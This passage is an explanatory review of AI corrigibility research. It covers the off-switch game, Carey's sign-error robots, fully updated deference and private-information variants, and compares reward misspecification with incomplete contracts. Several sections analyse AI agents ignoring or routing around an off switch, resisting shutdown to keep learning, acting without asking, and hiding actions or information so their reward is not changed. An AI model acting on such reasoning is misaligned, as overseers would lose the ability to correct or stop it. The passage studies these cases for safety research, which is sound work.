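Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model, in which people err less often when more is at stake: π(U) = 1/(1+e^(−U/β)). At β = 0 the human is perfectly rational, and as β grows her choices become random. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a standard identity gives E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], where π′ is the slope of π. Substituting this into the definition of Δ gives

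Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction)

The human corrects the robot when she overrides its best guess, by switching it off if μ is positive or letting it act if μ is negative. The second term is how much utility corrections would lose, on average, if they did not depend on U. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's choice depends on U.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives a simple threshold for this case. The robot is willing to wait exactly when |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). At β = 10, a person wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 27 percent of the time. If σ = 20, the robot would still wait for her when μ is between −20 and 20.

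Designers can make a robot defer more reliably by making it more uncertain, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a robot that receives a noisy hint about what each customer wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. When its designer overstated the noise in the hint, the robot became more willing to wait for a person's decision but produced less value. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, since a robot with no information about what the customer wants can't work out which action to propose.

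### Listening without deferring

Neth argues that these results undermine any guarantee of deference. People mishear questions, lie about what they want and deceive themselves, and at any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough stops deferring. In the last row of the table, an error rate of 1.2 percent is enough to make the robot stop deferring.

Neth also separates deferring from learning. Suppose the error rate in that row is 2 percent and the traveller says no. The assistant then puts the chance that she would like the hotel at about 16 percent. But she would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose 5 if she didn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8. The assistant would therefore be willing to hear her answer, but would book even if she said no. If it had to obey her, it would expect about 39.7, slightly less than the 40 it expects from booking at once.

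A robot with accurate beliefs would be acting sensibly here. Neth accepts this but replies that deference then depends on the robot's prior. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write a correct reward function, but a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to write. The 1.2 percent figure assumes that people err equally often at all stakes. If they rarely refuse hotels they would love, the assistant has more reason to wait.

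Neth's other objection is that a robot may not value learning. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a real machine could not be certain of doing it. These points count against a proof that robots will always defer, but they do not show how often robots would fail to defer. Neth thinks that failures could be common, and that even one could be disastrous if the action were irreversible.

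### Errors in the robot

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines misspecification in the robot itself. A preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10 percent of robots, a programmer's sign error changes the first formula to 2 + 52θ. These robots value the risky action at 2 or 54, so they choose it whatever they learn about θ. The result is −50 in 5 percent of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other cases contribute at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

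An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help. The faulty robot takes a shutdown order as evidence about θ, but under its reward function no value of θ makes shutting down the best choice. Hard-coding the robot to obey the order does help, because the human can then ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot heads for the risky one. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9.

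The average turns negative again if the robot can take a route that avoids the button. Carey tried two fixes. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down as well, which reduces the average to 0. A shutdown reward equal to what the robot would expect from continuing works if the detour leaves the robot worse off, but fails if the detour benefits it even slightly.

Carey argues that a shutdown button should not depend on an error-free prior and reward function. Any safety method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, but people need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a robot with no incentive to remove it, and thinks that a CIRL model could describe such a system. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out a more basic limitation, that the off-switch theorem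 applies only to a robot that already tries to maximise the human's utility. Building such a robot is itself an open problem.

### Fully updated deference

The robot may also stop deferring because it has learned enough. In the original game, it can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, develops this into a general objection.

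Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a robot that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The robot starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch, which suggests that blue paperclips are wrong. Suppose the other two goals are equally likely, and achieving one is worth nothing if the other is right. Guessing, or making half of each, achieves half the maximum value on average. Shutting down is better if people would achieve more than half without the robot. But the robot can do better still by staying on, finding out which goal is right and then pursuing it. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

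Defenders of reward uncertainty can answer that this is harmless if the true reward is among the robot's hypotheses and the evidence leads the robot to it, because the robot is then correct that shutting down would be a loss. If the robot learns the wrong reward, the fault lies in its prior, which is the kind of error Carey described.

This answer correctly identifies the fault, but it gives up much of what people wanted from corrigibility, which was protection in case nobody manages to write a prior that leads to the right values. Uncertainty about the reward can't provide that protection once the robot has learned all it can. It can still help while people know important things about their preferences that the robot hasn't learned.

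Russell told Astral Codex Ten that a method for discovering human values would be real progress even if nobody could write the values down. He compared it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that a rule for learning values could be much simpler than the values themselves, but replied that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the robot still has no reason to accept shutdown. Russell maintained that the robot would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper.

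### Repeated and costly questions

The original game has one round, so a robot that shuts down gives up only the action it proposed. Suppose the travel assistant has ten separate bookings to make, each with the same prospects as in Russell's example, and the traveller can refuse a hotel only by pressing the off switch. If she refuses the first, obeying would give up nine more bookings, worth 18 each, so the assistant does better to ignore the switch and ask about the next one. This problem goes away if she has a separate way to refuse a single hotel. A rational traveller would then use the off switch only if she expected nothing good from the remaining bookings, and the assistant would have no reason to resist.

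Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the theorem also assumes asking takes none of the person's time or attention. In Russell's example asking gains 8, so it is worthwhile only if the traveller's time and attention are worth less than that. When U ranges from −10 to 90, the gain is only 0.5, and even a brief interruption could outweigh it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when an agent should use a person's limited capacity for oversight, without having the agent infer what the person wants.

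A robot that skips minor questions may still ask about serious doubts and stop whenever someone tells it to. It is not corrigible if corrigibility means waiting before every action, but there is a good case for accepting this approximate corrigibility, since it could prevent the worst outcomes without making the robot too tiresome to use. However, this approach relies on the robot to recognise which actions are doubtful, and a robot with a sign error in its reward function would not recognise them.

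### Private information

So far the human has known everything relevant to U. Garber and colleagues give the human and the robot different information. In their main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

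| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approves on version 2.0, where it is 2. The average payoff across the four combinations is then (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to wait only when the code is modern. When it waits, she can infer that the code is modern. She makes the same choices as before, and the pair earns (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have refused to run. The assistant should therefore sometimes act without asking her, even though both players are rational and want the same thing.

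One remedy is for the assistant to tell her what it knows. If she learns the type of code, she can approve exactly the two good combinations, which is worth 2, and the assistant can always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that more communication never lowers the best achievable payoff. But partial communication can make the assistant defer less. In some games, allowing it one extra message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

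Giving the human more information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if she sees only the first digit. If she sees the full number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. She can now tell 1.1 from 1.0, and she approves on 1.1, where the code does well on average across types. Asking her about that one type so no longer prevents its failure on 1.1, and only loses a small gain on 1.0, where she refuses. How often an assistant defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves someone, and bypassing a person is not, by itself, evidence that an assistant has the wrong goal.

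An agent may also stop deferring to a person when a second agent is present. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents, each optimistic about its own advertising campaign and pessimistic about the other's. Each would consult the manager if the other were off. When both are on, they launch without asking, because an agent that waits risks letting the manager run only the other campaign.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) makes deference a goal in its own right by ranking it above access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and task reward, in that order. Nayebi proves that an agent with these priorities waits for the human's decision even when information is private. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility does not guarantee a net benefit to the human, who still has to switch the agent off when its action would do harm.

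## Filling gaps in contracts and in reward functions

In the off-switch game, one person supplies whatever the objective left out, and she has to be present and well informed when a decision is needed. Contracts also have gaps, which matter when something happens that the parties didn't provide for. Courts have filled such gaps for centuries, often long after the parties fell into dispute.

### How courts treat silence

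A court starts with interpretation, working out what the written words meant to the parties. If the words don't settle the dispute, the court may fill the gap by supplying a term for the situation the contract doesn't cover. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) trace one way of doing this, which lawyers call implying a term, to *The Moorcock*, an 1889 English case about a contract to use a wharf. The contract did not promise a safe berth, but the court read in a duty to take reasonable care that the berth was safe, because the deal would have been unworkable otherwise. A later English court imagined a bystander suggesting the missing term during the negotiations. If both parties would have answered "Oh, of course!", the term is part of the contract.

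Often it is less obvious which term should fill a gap in a contract. Under a rule from the UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international contracts, the court should supply an appropriate term, considering the parties' intention, the nature and purpose of the contract, good faith and reasonableness (reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*). According to the commentary on a similar rule in Trans-Lex, an online collection of commercial law principles, the court may turn to the other factors only if it can't establish the parties' intention with enough certainty.

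The law also has default rules, which supply a term when the parties have not chosen one. Many defaults copy what most parties would have agreed to, so that people don't have to write it down every time. US sales law, for instance, supplies a reasonable price when a contract for goods omits one. Schwartz and Scott (2016) object that general defaults tend to fail because the right term depends on context that the rules' drafters can't know. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, points out that some gaps, such as a missing price, only concern how to divide the gains from the deal. No single price is best for both sides, so Ben-Shahar explores filling such gaps in favour of the party with more bargaining power.

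In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described a default with a different purpose, the penalty default. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) defines it as a rule that fills a gap in a way at least one party dislikes, to induce the parties to reveal information by contracting around it. A common illustration is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late and the mill stood idle. The court denied the mill's owners their lost profits because the carrier had not known that the mill would stop without the shaft. Customers who stand to lose unusually large amounts therefore have a reason to tell the carrier beforehand. Scholars still dispute which real rules, if any, are penalty defaults.

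### From employees to reward functions

In the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the human and robot to an employer and employee, whom economists call the principal and the agent. An employee has her own desires, so the employer has to design incentives. But they argued that misalignment in AI arises entirely from a difference in information, since people who could describe the correct reward could program it in. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the comparison to contracts, calling the impossibility of specifying the right reward for every state "directly analogous" to the contractual incompleteness studied by the economist Jean Tirole. In Tirole's account, parties leave some contingencies out on purpose because working through them all would be wasteful.

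Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expanded this remark into a list of parallel causes in 2018.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of everything | The designer can't either, which leads to side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| A court couldn't verify the relevant facts | No known method can learn the reward |
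| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to complete the contract | The designer expects a third party to complete the reward |
| Silence gives someone a strategic advantage | The designer hides information from the learner, or the robot protects its current reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that the last row is the loosest parallel, because machines don't bargain over their rewards. Someone negotiating a contract may avoid mentioning a risk because doing so would reveal private information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's nearest equivalents are a designer who withholds data so that a system generalises better, and a future robot that withholds information so that people won't rewrite its reward.

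Besides specifying rewards more carefully, a designer should sometimes deliberately weaken the reward for something she can measure well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow this point from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argued that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than linking their pay to test scores, because teachers paid by scores would neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, a self-driving car with a strong reward for speed may fail to cooperate with other drivers, since cooperation is hard to reward. A weaker reward for speed could therefore produce better driving overall.

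### The vase

The 2018 paper makes its main case with an example that Dario Amodei and colleagues had used in 2016. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, a vase stands in its usual path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward counts only boxes. A person hired on the same terms, at a fixed amount per box with no mention of vases, would walk around the vase.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by saying that her contract includes an implied term against breaking things, in addition to its written terms. If she ignored it, the employer might deduct the cost of the vase or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. Because both sides know this in advance, the employer can hire her without listing every object in the building, and she can rely on limits to what he may demand. For example, she wouldn't have to finish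 the job if he locked her out.

They conjecture from this that any robust solution to alignment will need normative resources from outside the reward written for a particular task. The robot needs a person's ability to work out how a community would judge an action in its context. They consider a list of rules about vases as impossible to complete as a contract. The right action changes if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need. It may change again if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods.

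They distinguish learning norms from learning preferences. A preference is how one individual ranks two options, while a norm is a lasting pattern in how a group behaves and what it punishes. A norm need not match what any one member would like. Norms may even partly shape preferences, since people often consider how others will react when they choose. A robot that had learned exactly what its employer wanted might still be unable to predict what the neighbours would consider wrong.

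Knowing the norm is not enough to make a robot follow it, because a robot can't be shamed or lose its wages. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose giving the robot a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge an action wrongful, much as people internalise criticism from childhood. But someone has to design that loss too, and it could be misspecified like any other reward. If the robot predicted only the criticism it would actually receive, it could reduce the loss by hiding what it had done. It would have to predict how people would judge the action if they knew about it.

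The example explains persuasively where the missing term comes from. It gives weaker support to the claim that every robust solution needs such a source, and the paper offers no proof or experiment for that claim. The worker might also avoid the vase simply because she knows that owners value their vases, and a robot could learn that as a fact about preferences.

### Running the vase through inverse reward design

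In inverse reward design (IRD), if the training rooms contained no vases, the robot's belief about vases stays at its prior, as Rob's belief about lava did. If that prior is uninformative, only worst-case planning protects the vase, but it protects worthless obstacles equally.

Suppose a robot can take a direct route of 4 steps, which crushes an object, or a detour of 8 steps. It loses 1 point per step, and 10 more for crushing the object if anyone cares about it. If the robot plans for the worst case and thinks someone might care, it will go around an empty paper bag as well as a vase.

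Suppose the robot knows there is a 95 percent chance that people mind a broken vase and a 2 percent chance that they mind a crushed bag. Going through the vase is worth −4 − 9.5 = −13.5 on average, compared with −8 for the detour, so the robot walks around it. Going over the bag is worth −4.2, so the robot goes straight ahead. It needs no special caution to make these choices. If the boxes hold urgent medical equipment and each step subtracts 5 points, the direct route through the vase is worth −29.5 and the detour −40, so the robot should break the vase.

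The 95 percent has to come from knowledge of how people treat vases in general, since it can't come from the reward or the training rooms. The outside resources of the 2018 paper would enter IRD through this knowledge. Gap filling then depends largely on whether the robot has a good prior.

### Guessing a hidden term

Arbel and Hoffman tested how well people and language models fill gaps in real contracts. They hid one clause, described a dispute it would have settled, and asked readers to choose the clause's likely effect from four options. They could mark the answers because they had the original clause. The first three contracts concerned a musician's booking agency, a law firm's fee and a supplier of plastic bottles.

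The 465 members of the public chose correctly 55 percent of the time on average, compared with 59 percent for the 48 lawyers and judges and 88 percent for the six language models. The models scored 87 percent on 119 further contracts, mostly filed in 2026.

To find out what the models relied on, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the three original contracts to favour the other side, and accuracy fell to 60 percent. When given only a contract's title and the dispute, the models still scored 68 percent. In the law firm and bottle cases, accuracy did not fall without the text, but for the musician's less typical contract it fell almost to chance. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the particular text. The averages fit this estimate, since the models scored 43 points above chance (25 percent) without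 the contract and 63 points above it with the contract.

General expectations help least when the parties wanted something unusual. Among the 119 contracts, the models were right about 94 percent of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal default, and about 60 percent of the time when it didn't. A language model sorted the clauses into these groups, so the split is approximate. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and in each the hidden clause reversed a convention. One let a licensee pass its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. Arbel and Hoffman note that 60 percent is still higher than the score of every human group they tested, but those groups had read only the original three contracts, so the results are not directly comparable.

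This is encouraging for reward design when the gaps concern common objects such as vases, because a language model has probably learned enough about ordinary life to give a robot a sensible prior over them. It is less encouraging when a designer wants something unconventional and fails to say so, because the same prior will lead the robot towards the conventional answer. Consulting a second model may not reveal the mistake, because the models tended to make the same errors.

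The gaps in the experiment were also easier to fill, because the parties had thought about each hidden term, negotiated it and written it down, whereas nobody had thought about the vase. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that they manufactured the gaps and that their results provide little evidence about matters on which the parties disagreed. They also did not test objectives for AI systems. A commercial contract has many connected clauses about price, risk and termination, each of which is a clue to the others. A reward function may be only a handful of numbers, so filling its gaps would depend even more on the prior.

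Their proposal for courts still suggests a useful precaution. Parties could name a model in the contract and run it before signing to see how it would fill gaps in the terms. Similarly, a designer could ask a robot before deployment which unwritten terms it had inferred from the reward function.

### The other models as legal devices

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield connect the off switch with control rights, which give someone authority to decide whatever an enforceable contract doesn't settle. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the practical ability to decide. A person who has an off switch but no idea what the robot is about to do has only formal authority. The off-switch game can therefore also be read as a question about whether the robot has a reason to tell the person what they need to know.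 Aghion and Tirole also argue that an agent who expects the principal to overrule it has less reason to investigate, so a principal can sometimes gain by staying uninformed. Human oversight could similarly discourage a robot from learning about its surroundings.

The 2018 paper also compares changing a robot's reward with renegotiating a contract. An employee whose contract turns out badly for the employer may demand payment to change it, and the original terms determine how much she can demand. A powerful AI system might similarly need an incentive to accept a new reward. One of the fixes that Carey tested provides such an incentive by giving the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it would expect from continuing. A robot that is uncertain about its reward may not need an incentive, because it may value the correction as information.

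The papers don't compare the other models with particular legal devices, but such comparisons help show what each model leaves out. IRD is like reading a clause in light of the circumstances in which the parties wrote it, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared IRD with ordinary conversation. A court can also consult the parties' earlier dealings and trade customs, while an IRD robot has only the reward, the training environment and its prior.

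Worst-case planning resembles a cautious default, and in some cases a penalty default. For example, a robot that walks around every paper bag gives its designer a reason to tell it that bags don't matter. But a penalty default works by prompting a party to disclose what it already knows, so it can't prompt a warning about lava from a designer who has never thought of lava. A robot that asked her about the unfamiliar ground might get that warning.

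Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is closest to a long working relationship, in which the parties settle details as they go. Economists usually explain such arrangements between people by what each side would lose if the relationship ended. The CIRL robot needs no such threat because it shares the human's reward. The model also assumes that the human's preferences stay fixed, although people in long relationships change their minds.

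### Where contracts and rewards differ

Courts look for the shared intent of two parties, while IRD infers the intent of one designer, who may not own the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count users and other affected people among the humans whose values matter. Norms can protect a bystander whom the designer ignored. A better estimate of the designer's wishes would not, because if the designer truly doesn't care about a neighbour's vase, a perfect IRD robot will learn to give it no value.

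A contract or reward function can be silent about an event for several reasons. Arbel and Hoffman distinguish parties who never thought of the event, parties who understood each other but saved the cost of writing it down, and parties who couldn't agree. IRD handles the first case well. But a designer may leave vases out of a reward function because she assumes that any decent robot avoids breaking things. Her silence then signals that she accepts the usual default, and IRD has no way to represent this. If the designer and the users disagree, there may be no shared intention to find. Arbel and Hoffman regard such cases as the true gaps, and say that a court that fills them at all should pay little attention to what the parties would have wanted.

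The most basic objection is that contract theory deals with agents who have their own interests, while a machine has only the goal people give it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that the machine's goal is the reward as written. Once training starts on a wrong reward, different actions are best for the machine and the human, so their interests conflict even if the machine has no wish to deceive anyone. This answers the objection for a robot that maximises a proxy, but not for an ideal CIRL robot, which maximises the human's true reward and only lacks information. Incentives and buyouts therefore matter mainly when the attempt to build that ideal robot has failed, while implied terms could help either robot.

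*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Gillian Hadfield, extends the comparison to language models. It treats an action and the reward for it as a contract between a developer or user and the model. A rule such as "no harmful bias" is incomplete because both "harmful" and "bias" depend on context. To help fill such gaps, the paper proposes using social norms, economic methods for combining the preferences of different groups, and contract-like rules. These rules include published documentation of a model's performance and constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its answers according to written principles. The paper deliberately leaves out technical details, so it is a research agenda more than a test of the idea.

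Stanczak and colleagues also warn against taking the contract metaphor too literally. Treating alignment as a contract to complete suggests a few well-defined parties and a designer who repairs the omissions, but many people affected by a language model never had a say in its objective. They see the gaps as an opportunity to let those people help decide what the model should optimise, and think who writes the contract matters more than making it complete.
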